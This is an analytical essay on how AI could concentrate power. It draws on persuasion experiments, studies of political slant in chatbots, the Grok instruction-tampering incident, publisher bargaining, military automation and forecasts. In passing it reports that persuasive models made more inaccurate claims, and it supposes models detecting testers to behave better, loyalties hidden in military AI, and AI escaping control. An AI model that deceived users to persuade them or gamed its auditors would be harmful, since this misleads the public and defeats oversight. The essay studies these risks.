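| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of topics, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
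| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | An instruction to argue with facts | About 13 points |

Most of the human groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

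In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The experiments favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations were in writing, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They also did not know the people they were trying to persuade. A friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician might do better. But political campaigns already send billions of text messages per election, mostly from strangers, so the experiments resemble at least one real kind of campaigning.

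### Why persuasive AI makes more false claims

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. This suggests that AI might have a smaller advantage in spoken conversation, because listeners can't take in 300 words at once.

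*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, pointed the same way. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. A model told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that have worked for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

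The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a second AI system, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy generally fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
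|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | about 7 |

David Rand, a co-author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot required to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The falsehoods don't seem to help. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more honest without making it less persuasive.

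Listeners give developers little reason to make their models accurate, though. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A campaign that used a model careless with facts would gain votes as easily as an honest rival, unless journalists or opponents caught the false claims.

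The link between facts and persuasion may not hold for every model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction to offer facts, its persuasive effect fell from 17 points to 13.

Whether persuasive AI concentrates power depends partly on how many people can build it. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

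Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make a small open-weight model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. So a few companies probably can't keep persuasive AI to themselves, but they may have an audience that a small campaign lacks.

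### What these effects would mean in an election

The best-known experiments with voters come from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, who published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Similar experiments followed before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier American elections. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points, but Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives 2.3. In Canada and Poland, voters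 who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". Liking a candidate more is different from voting for them, and Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more sceptical than in ordinary life, or more attentive.

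Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are largely separate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In their second experiment, people who had discussed the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it with their own name and email address than people who had chatted about something else. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. For example, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause.

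In an election, AI might therefore do more to get a party's sympathisers to vote than to convert its opponents. But voting can take more effort than signing a petition, because people may have to register in advance and queue.

Changes in opinion also fade. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and the extra willingness to donate had disappeared. A campaign would need to reach people shortly before polling day, or repeatedly.

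The hardest part of persuading voters by chatbot is getting them to talk to it. The researchers paid participants to talk politics for several minutes, and most voters wouldn't do that unpaid. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to engage, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. They still concluded that chatbots posed no substantial new threat, because ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. The models have since become more persuasive, which should lower the cost per voter, but people may be just as reluctant to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

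Suppose a conversation changes the vote of one in 20 people who have it. If a campaign gets 2% of voters to have such a conversation, 0.1% of voters change sides, which moves the gap between the candidates by 0.2 points. That would change the result of only a very close election. If 40% of voters had the conversation, the gap would move by 4 points, enough to decide many elections. Hardly any campaign could get 40% of voters into a conversation, but the owner of an assistant that people already use every day wouldn't have to persuade them to start one.

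### Slant in everyday answers

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and some of those conversations are about politics. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, and users ask it to settle public arguments. People come to these systems with their own questions, so a provider with a political aim would not have to find an audience or hold its attention.

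A model can influence people even when nobody has told it to persuade them. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues, had people exchange five messages with an AI about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and measured which candidate they leaned towards before and after. Participants moved towards Biden on average, although the models had no instructions to favour either candidate.

Models also differ in political slant depending on who made them. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries and companies to describe thousands of political figures, then measured how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models differed in how favourably they described figures involved in conflicts between their countries, and Western models also differed among themselves on subjects such as inclusion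 and inequality. The same model could describe a person more favourably in one language than another when prompted in Chinese and English.

This can happen without a company intending it, partly because models learn from text that governments influence. Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found material from China's state-coordinated media in a large public collection of training text. When they gave an open-weight model extra training on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also described these leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. A government that controls its newspapers may therefore influence foreign AI systems without contacting the companies that make them.

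In the voter experiments in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the models seem to reproduce the uneven quality of what people share online. If so, the text a model learned from could put a party at a disadvantage even if nobody intended to harm it.

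Someone could also deliberately slant an AI system's answers. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, but a small change in tone on relevant questions would have been much harder to spot.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, for example by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This did not happen in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In their August 2025 study, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. But the topics were immigration and the minimum wage, and a supplier might behave differently if the topic were government regulation of its own business.

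The effects of slant could last longer than those of open persuasion because people return to the same assistant week after week, which would renew them as they fade, but no one has tested this. The September 2026 follow-up measured the effects of brief encounters, and nobody has yet compared the opinions of large groups who used differently slanted assistants for a year. The evidence does show that slant exists and that a short conversation with a slanted model can shift people's opinions slightly.

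### What happens to the people who find things out

A slanted answer from an AI system does less harm when people can check it against a newspaper, a university or an official statistic. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI will make it harder for the producers of such information to earn a living.

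An old problem in economics is that information is often expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Societies have worked around this with copyright and patents, public funding for research, secrecy, and sometimes tolerance of monopolies. Producers have also had some protection because information was hard to use. Someone had to find a long report, read it and understand it before they could profit from it.

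AI removes much of this last protection. Copyright covers the wording of an article but generally not the facts in it. An AI system can take the facts from thousands of articles and answer a reader's question directly. The reader then has less reason to visit the newspaper, which loses the subscription or advertising income that paid for the reporting.

A single publisher has little power to make an AI company pay for its work. Suppose news about a city is worth £1 million a year to the company, and ten newspapers report the same main events. If one newspaper refuses to let the company use its work, the company loses almost nothing by relying on the other nine, so it has no reason to pay. If all ten refuse together, the company loses the full £1 million a year, and the newspapers can negotiate for a good part of it.

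Vincent and colleagues therefore want producers of information to bargain collectively, through organisations that negotiate payment and limits on how companies use the material. Governments would have to clarify that this doesn't break competition law, which usually forbids rivals from fixing prices together. Without such bargaining, Vincent and colleagues expect only the most powerful companies and governments to profit from new information, because only they will be large enough to exploit it themselves or keep it private. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which financial, informational and market power ends up with very few actors, or only one.

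Their paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how much income producers have lost to AI. They say that file sharing and social media had weakened the incentives for journalism and art long before chatbots, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further decline AI caused. The argument about bargaining power is stronger than the forecast because it assumes only that copying is cheap and that many producers have similar material.

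Collective bargaining could earn publishers more money but leave the AI industry with fewer competitors. If publishers charged a high price for their material, the largest AI companies could pay it, but a university or a small developer might not be able to. Lower prices for small developers could reduce this problem, if the bargaining organisations agreed to them.

Publishers could also create a danger by withholding their articles from AI companies. State media are free to read, and their owners want them to spread. If independent newspapers withheld their articles and state media did not, state media would make up a larger share of what models learn from. The effect could be large in languages with few independent newspapers.

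The loss of journalists would weaken other checks on power too. An official who wants to expose an illegal order needs to tell someone who has the time to verify the story and the money to defend it in court. An AI system can search government accounts for signs of corruption, but only if the government publishes them.

### Can AI help people reason better?

The same persuasive skill can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. The participants' beliefs weakened, and the effect was still there two months later. Waldron reports a later experiment in which AI arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that people responded to the arguments and weren't just deferring to a machine.

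But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Whether such conversations leave the public better informed depends on the aims of whoever writes the model's instructions.

Some uses of AI improve a discussion without taking a side. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in heated online political arguments, which users could accept, change or ignore. When one person in a conversation had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. A tool like this carries less risk of concentrating influence because it helps people state their own opinions, although its owner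 could still decide whose wording needed softening.

AI can also inform people. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too, so AI should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

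Competition between models should limit how much influence any one of them has. A user who suspected one assistant was biased could ask another. In nearly all the persuasion experiments, participants heard only one side, but in a real campaign both parties could use AI, and their efforts would partly cancel out, as advertising does now. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners who can't afford professionals.

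Competition works less well against slant that nobody notices, or that several models share because they learned from the same text. It might also divide people if they choose the assistant that agrees with them. A country whose citizens trust different AI systems would have trouble agreeing on basic facts, which is bad for democracy, but no single company would control what everyone believed. The risk of concentrated power is greatest if one or two assistants serve almost everybody, or if one government can pressure all the companies.

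### Possible brakes

The most basic protection is to keep several providers in the market, and they should not all be open to pressure from the same people. Five American companies that all need the president's goodwill would give less protection than five that don't. A publicly run model, like the public option that Schneier proposes, or a good open-weight model from another country would be harder for one government to influence, though each could have its own biases.

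Companies could also publish the instructions they give their models, which are usually written in plain language and tell the model how to behave before the user asks anything. After the incident with Grok, xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could see any changes. Publishing instructions makes it harder for a company, or an employee acting alone, to secretly add a political one. It doesn't reveal slant that comes from training, because that slant is stored in billions of numbers inside the model, which people can't read the way they read instructions.

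Outsiders can find this slant by testing the model's answers. Suppose a model describes one party favourably 52% of the time and its rival 48% of the time, when the two deserve equal treatment. Someone who asks 20 political questions a year would be unlikely to notice, but a tester who collected about 2,500 answers on each party would detect the difference roughly four times in five. The test would be cheap because software can ask the questions.

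A company being tested might recognise the testers and give them more careful answers, much as some car makers designed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Testers could make this harder by using ordinary accounts and asking the kinds of questions real users ask. They would also have to decide what equal treatment means. If one party's politicians have been involved in more scandals, a model that describes both parties equally favourably misleads its users. Publishing the questions and letting groups with different politics run their own tests would at least show where those groups disagree.

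Current law is poorly suited to dealing with slanted AI answers. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that data protection and content rules treat harm as a violation of an individual's rights, and so struggle with effects on public debate. An AI system may give a million slightly one-sided answers without giving any user grounds to complain. Regulators could require AI companies to give outside testers access to their systems. This would not require regulators to judge individual answers or give a government the power to decide what counts as neutral.

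Warning labels would probably achieve less, because Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. Familiarity with the technology may help a little. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people who know more about how AI models work are less easily swayed by them. But participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell false claims from true ones, so regular outside checks of chatbots' accuracy would probably protect users better than asking them to be careful.

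## Which channel comes first, and do the others depend on it?

The protections against each channel rely on one another. A ruler with a loyal robot army could shut down the people who test chatbots for slant, and rules for robot armies would achieve little if nobody could find out whether the army was following them. It therefore matters which channel's protections would fail first and whether the rest would follow. Researchers disagree about this, partly because "coming first" could mean changing earliest, driving the other channels, or being able to concentrate power alone.

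### Is automation the engine of the rest?

Soldiers, officials, scientists and journalists are all workers. If they lose the power to refuse because machines do their jobs, every channel depends on automation. Hadshar takes roughly this view. She told 80,000 Hours that automation is the main reason to expect extreme concentration, because labour is valuable, everybody has it and nobody can confiscate it. Dean Ball, of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made a similar argument in September 2026 in the first post on the team's blog. He wrote that states have needed people to fight and administer, and have paid them by taxing what other people earned or produced.

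Automation would also make money more powerful. Today a billionaire who wants a hundred thousand people to do something has to find people with the right skills, persuade them and coordinate them, and Hadshar points out that organisations become less efficient beyond a certain size. With enough computing power, the same billionaire could run more copies of an AI system instead.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the labour-first argument as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The paper classes this as an unintended risk that arises from many AI systems together. Much of the risk management it describes therefore comes late, and concerns how societies absorb AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

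But the labour-first argument conflates machines becoming able to do human work with wages falling. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, including 1 million soldiers and police and 3 million civil servants. Replacing those 4 million with machines would remove 4% of the jobs. The labour share might barely change, but the government would no longer need anyone who could refuse its orders. Conversely, most office workers could lose their jobs while the army and police stayed human. Machines that can replace people are probably necessary for extreme concentration of power through most channels, but a collapse in wages isn't.

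Hadshar also thinks manual workers may gain leverage for a while if AI learns office work before machines can do physical work. People could use that period to strengthen their institutions.

### Can force overrule everything else?

Wealth and elections both depend in the end on people who are willing to use force, because a fortune consists largely of legal claims that someone must enforce, and a vote counts only if the loser leaves office. Force depends on them much less. A parliament can't stop a mutinous army from closing it without the help of other soldiers. Someone with a large enough automated force could seize fortunes, cancel elections and close newspapers, and even the richest person in the country couldn't disarm them.

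Hadshar takes this danger seriously but doubts that it is the best place to intervene. She expects many seizures of power to come at the end of a long, messy process, when the world looks very different. Some new organisation of people and AI might then seize power, and rules designed to protect today's US government from coups would not apply to it. Force also depends on other channels. Small units have taken over countries partly because everyone else believed the units had already won, and somebody has to pay for robots, build them and instruct them.

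The argument from timing is weaker for leaders already in office. Hadshar says a head of state could have military AI made loyal to them personally, even if several competing companies supplied it. This would require weak institutions and cooperative suppliers, but not a sudden leap in AI research. By contrast, a company that secretly built a robot army would need to be far ahead of everyone else.

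### Does everything start with knowledge?

Two arguments put knowledge first. One is that an AI able to build better AI could also design weapons, run companies and advise ministers, so a large lead in research would become a lead everywhere. The other is that such a lead could disable the safeguard of independent testing. Hadshar argues that if one company's systems were far ahead, an army would struggle to test them, because the only AI capable of examining them would come from the same company.

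A company that leads in research is still vulnerable to its government, though, as the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed. It stays vulnerable to such orders until it turns its lead into something the government fears or can't do without.

The other argument is about why people might fail to unite against extreme power concentration, even though almost everybody would lose from it, including most of the people who are powerful now. Hadshar's main explanations are that events could move too fast and that people might not understand what was happening. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most compute, or what companies and governments have agreed in private. They may find it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a change that would shut them out of power for good. War and unemployment would also distract them. People who can't see the danger won't use their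 votes, strikes or money against it.

But seeing the danger might not be enough. Hadshar suggests that anyone who owns some capital could become so rich that they would accept losing political influence. If AI advanced very fast, there would also be little time to gain power by shaping what people believe. 80,000 Hours concludes that interfering with people's understanding probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself, but could make other routes easier.

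### Do the other kinds of power matter only once they capture the state?

Money, weapons and persuasion mostly change collective decisions by changing what governments do. The state decides who owns what, which companies may merge and whom the army obeys. An AI company with enormous profits but no political influence is mainly a large taxpayer. On this view, the other channels matter as routes to political power. The state is also best placed to remedy concentrated power, because no other body can tax a whole country's capital, write binding rules for armed drones or force a company to open its records.

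These same powers make the state worth capturing. People disagree about whether a government or a company would be the worse dictator. Hadshar says that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would expect Google to be more competent, and others would trust the stronger checks on governments.

A company might also become powerful without capturing any government, by outgrowing the rest of the world economically. Existing institutions might continue but be unable to enforce decisions that the company opposed.

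### How the channels feed one another

*Gradual Disempowerment* sets out in detail how a loss of influence in one part of society could spread to others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also made this case in *Position*, at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They divide society into the economy, culture and states, with armies as part of the state, and argue that all three broadly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also need human work and thought to function, which limits how far they can drift from human interests even when nobody is steering. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

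In culture, for example, harmful ideas can spread very well, but those that ruined their believers tended to disappear when the believers' communities failed. If AI systems created and passed on most of a culture, such ideas could keep spreading however badly their human believers fared.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that influence passing from one system to another can hurt people as easily as help them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another:

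- If the government paid an income to people whose jobs machines had taken, it would need its citizens less, and they would depend on it more.
- If it restricted harmful AI-made content, it would gain power over what people could hear.
- If citizens gained more direct control of the government, whoever shaped their opinions would gain control too.

80,000 Hours gives the example of an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give the combined company 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex has turned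 a research lead into political influence, and then into control over the advice the president receives. By 2035 the executives of the merging companies could stage a coup, though nobody does.

Knowing that these links exist isn't enough to tell how far the process would go. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on a scale of 100. Each point lost in the economy costs them 0.5 points in politics, and each point lost in politics costs them another 0.4 in the economy. The original 10 points lead to a loss of 5 in politics, then 2 more in the economy, then 1 more in politics. The losses keep shrinking, and the totals level off at 12.5 points in the economy and 6.25 in politics.

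The process runs away only if the product of the two rates is at least 1, as it would be at 1.2 and 0.9. The link could also reduce the loss. If voters won back 0.3 points for every point they were down, the loss would shrink from 10 points to under 8. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a good case that harmful links exist but doesn't estimate how strong they are.

### Objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*

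Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* think power would end up with a few people, and doubt that humans would lose it to machines. One asks how shareholders would lose out if they still owned the companies that AI runs. This commenter also expects that a politician who objected to gold statues of AI gods while people starve would win easily, and asks for a concrete scenario in which each step is plausible. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if the commenter's assumptions did not fail completely, and expected the assumption about AI rights to weaken first, presumably because AI systems that could own property would not need human owners.

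Ownership may also protect people less than the commenter thinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position, though in that case power passed from one group of people to another. If the commenter is right that shareholders would keep control, a small group would still hold most of the power.

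Another objection is that good AI advisers would prevent the problem. People could ask their AI what was going to happen, and if the answer was bad, ask what to do about it. One commenter replied that an AI that only follows people's wishes can't make them wiser, and called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". People may want a safe future but also not want to think about politics, and an AI could follow the second wish until it was too late. Good advice might also require millions of people to act together, which no adviser could arrange for one user.

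Davidson raises two further objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that reliably served human aims might give people more control over what happens. He also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas by the time a coup was an obvious danger it might be too late to stop it. How reassuring this second point is depends on which problem comes first. People would easily notice falling wages while they could still vote, but they might not notice a slow change in their own beliefs.

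Kulveit complained in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that readers often accept the economic argument and then avoid what it implies for states and culture. Some instead discuss whether machines will outdo people at everything. The complaint is fair to some replies, but it doesn't answer Davidson, who accepts the point about culture.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. The aristocracy also lost influence as economies grew, and people generally don't regret it. But the aristocracy's power spread to more people, so the comparison gives little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to concentrate power.

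*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, since mass unemployment could lead to unrest or a new government, and either could slow AI companies down.

British history is a mixed precedent for quiet disempowerment. The government still does many things in the king's name, though he has almost no say in them, and voters might one day be in a similar position. But British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was driven from the throne. If that is a guide, people who still hold real power are likely to notice a serious threat to it and fight back.

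### Deliberate seizure or drift?

People who fear a seizure of power and people who fear a slow drift mostly accept that both could happen. Hadshar says she and Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, disagree about how central seizures are. Both also worry about wealth and information, but she gives them more weight. She says she is uncertain how much priority AI-enabled seizures of power deserve, and reports that some people find them too far-fetched to prioritise while others are confident they are the most important danger.

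When pressed, she says she thinks scenarios in which powerful people act strategically are both more worrying and more likely than purely structural ones. She points out that AI companies are already trying to be first to build AGI and that the United States is seeking dominance in AI, even though this could encourage everyone else to race.

The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties helps against a coup but does nothing about a government that has stopped needing its citizens. Hadshar adds that such audits could remove a check on governments, since a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to switch off its systems if a government misused them. Making AI companies more transparent would help against both drift and seizure. If she had to pick one area, she would choose to improve people's ability to understand what is happening, because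 that helps against every route.

In practice it may be hard to tell drift from seizure. Someone who benefits from drift has reason to keep it going, and a coup is easier if automation has already replaced the people who would have objected.

Ball describes the problem as structural. He argues that people could lose their power even if they kept voting, and he borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees that don't protect anyone by themselves. But he doesn't want power to be as dispersed as possible. He says the American founders aimed for a balance, which they described with metaphors from Newton's physics, like that of a solar system in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. He rejects both a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people and one in which a single company or a small group of companies controlled the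 economy.

Ball's principles include laws that favour individuals and small organisations over centralisation. He also wants ways to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, while letting people use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that these principles conflict to some extent. Ball works for OpenAI but writes that the views are his own. He doesn't say in the essay how much power would be too much for a company like OpenAI.

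### Could any channel do it alone?

One way to test these claims is to imagine that AI transforms a single channel while the other three work much as they do now.

Suppose first that machines do nearly all the work and a few people own them, but soldiers are still human, elections are honest and voters can choose among independent news sources. A majority could vote to tax the owners, and officials would collect the money. Owners might move their investments abroad, and inequality could be enormous. But people could still contest the arrangement, so it would fall short of extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it.

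If AI changed only military force, a president with a personally loyal automated army could quickly close parliament. The president would still need workers, taxpayers and officials, and a general strike might end the new government, as one helped to do in Berlin in 1920. But many dictators have ruled for decades over people whose work they needed. Force could therefore concentrate power within one country without the other channels, but probably not worldwide while other countries kept their own armies.

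An elected leader who used AI only to monitor officials and run ministries would have a harder time. The leader could punish critics and tilt an election, but journalists could report it and soldiers could refuse to defend the result. Hungary's voters removed a powerful incumbent despite state-controlled media. This route could seriously damage a democracy, but making the damage permanent would probably also require control of force or information.

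A company with only a research lead would still face governments, rivals and customers, and would have to use its lead to gain weapons, money or political influence. Control over beliefs is different, because people would not resist something they had come to want. If one assistant advised almost everybody and its owner could shape their opinions at will, voters in honest elections would give the owner whatever he asked for. The persuasion experiments found nothing close to this much influence.

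Of the four channels, military force could most easily override the others, but it is unlikely to come first, because an automated army depends on advances in AI, on money and on political decisions to buy it.

The table below is the author's reading of the evidence, not the result of a study. Knowledge has two rows because a research lead and influence over beliefs work very differently.

| Channel | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | Ease of prevention |
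|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Years or decades, perhaps with a sudden fall in wages | Fairly good while voters can tax owners, poor later | High for jobs and wages, lower for ownership | Hard, because competition pushes each company to automate |
| Military force | Years to build, then hours or days to use | Poor, especially once machines can maintain the weapons | High for a coup, low for hidden loyalties | Fairly easy before governments buy the weapons, very hard afterwards |
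| Legitimacy of elected government | Months or years | Fair while elections are honest and officials can refuse | Medium, because each step can look lawful | Medium, because leaders must accept limits on themselves |
| Knowledge: research lead | Months or years | Good if rivals can catch up, poor if the lead feeds itself | Low, because companies can keep their best models private | Hard, because a country that slows down alone helps its rivals |
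| Knowledge: beliefs | Probably years | Good while independent sources survive | Low for a slight slant | Medium, because outsiders can test public models cheaply |

The rating for preventing an automated coup may look generous, but governments buy most heavy weapons, so a few contracts and laws could cover a large share of them, whereas automation of ordinary work depends on decisions by millions of companies. This only works if governments want such rules, and the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some don't.

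Whether a concentration of power can be reversed depends a great deal on whether foreign rivals survive. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and that the Soviet Union lost a competition with countries that had different systems. A single world power would face neither threat. She also suggests that several surviving powers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world's resources, if the technology ever allowed it. She doubts claims that anything will last forever, but thinks that even ten years of extreme concentration would be worth preventing.

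The ratings for beliefs are the least certain, because nobody has tested the effect of relying on a slanted assistant for years.

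## How likely is each route, according to those who have put numbers on it?

Few people have published estimates of how likely AI is to lead to extreme concentration of power, and those who have did not all estimate the same outcome. Nothing like such concentration has ever happened, so nobody can check these forecasts against past cases. We can still learn from them who the forecasters expect to end up in power and which assumptions matter most.

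### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter dated 26 November, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

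The post gives a probability for each of the main routes, with wide ranges. Some of the numbers are gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model keeps the arithmetic consistent, but its results can't be more reliable than those inputs.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus rates these as less likely mainly because a company's government would probably notice its growing power and be able to block it.

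The autocratic route probably gets a high estimate because a small group that already rules a dictatorship has no elections to cancel or independent courts to defeat, so it mainly needs to win the AI race. American companies led in both compute and model quality in 2026, which is some evidence against a high estimate. But either lead could be lost, and the estimate covers the whole century.

Events in the United States give mixed evidence about how likely a president and a company are to act together. The government punished Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, which gave other companies a reason to cooperate. But Anthropic did refuse, and one of the two courts it turned to ruled in its favour. A president who needed only one willing company might still find one.

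### What the 23% counts

A limit of 25 people is easier to apply than a general definition of extreme concentration, but it gives some odd results. It would exclude thirty people who ruled the world together but include a committee of ten, even if its members disagreed and kept one another in check.

AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by the AI Futures Project, contains an example of such a committee. In one scenario, AI systems escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI development, and the head of the leading company becomes one of several people on an oversight committee. No single person is a dictator in the second scenario, but the project still considers it undesirable for one committee to hold so much power.

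The limit also leaves out a democracy that dominated the world while its voters kept control of their government. Far more than 25 people would hold power, yet most of humanity would have no say. An oligarchy of several thousand rich owners also wouldn't count. A dictator who lost power after ten years wouldn't count either, although Hadshar thinks even ten years of extreme concentration would be worth preventing.

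The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher figure, a probability above 50% that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy. In the author's simulation, public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can't respond fast enough to job losses. The simulation suggests that the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to challenge its assumptions.

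This figure deserves less weight, because it depends heavily on how fast AI replaces workers, and 2026 employment data show no sign of mass job losses. It also doesn't directly contradict the 23%, because a world of many separate autocracies might be stable with more than 25 people in charge.

### If alignment fails

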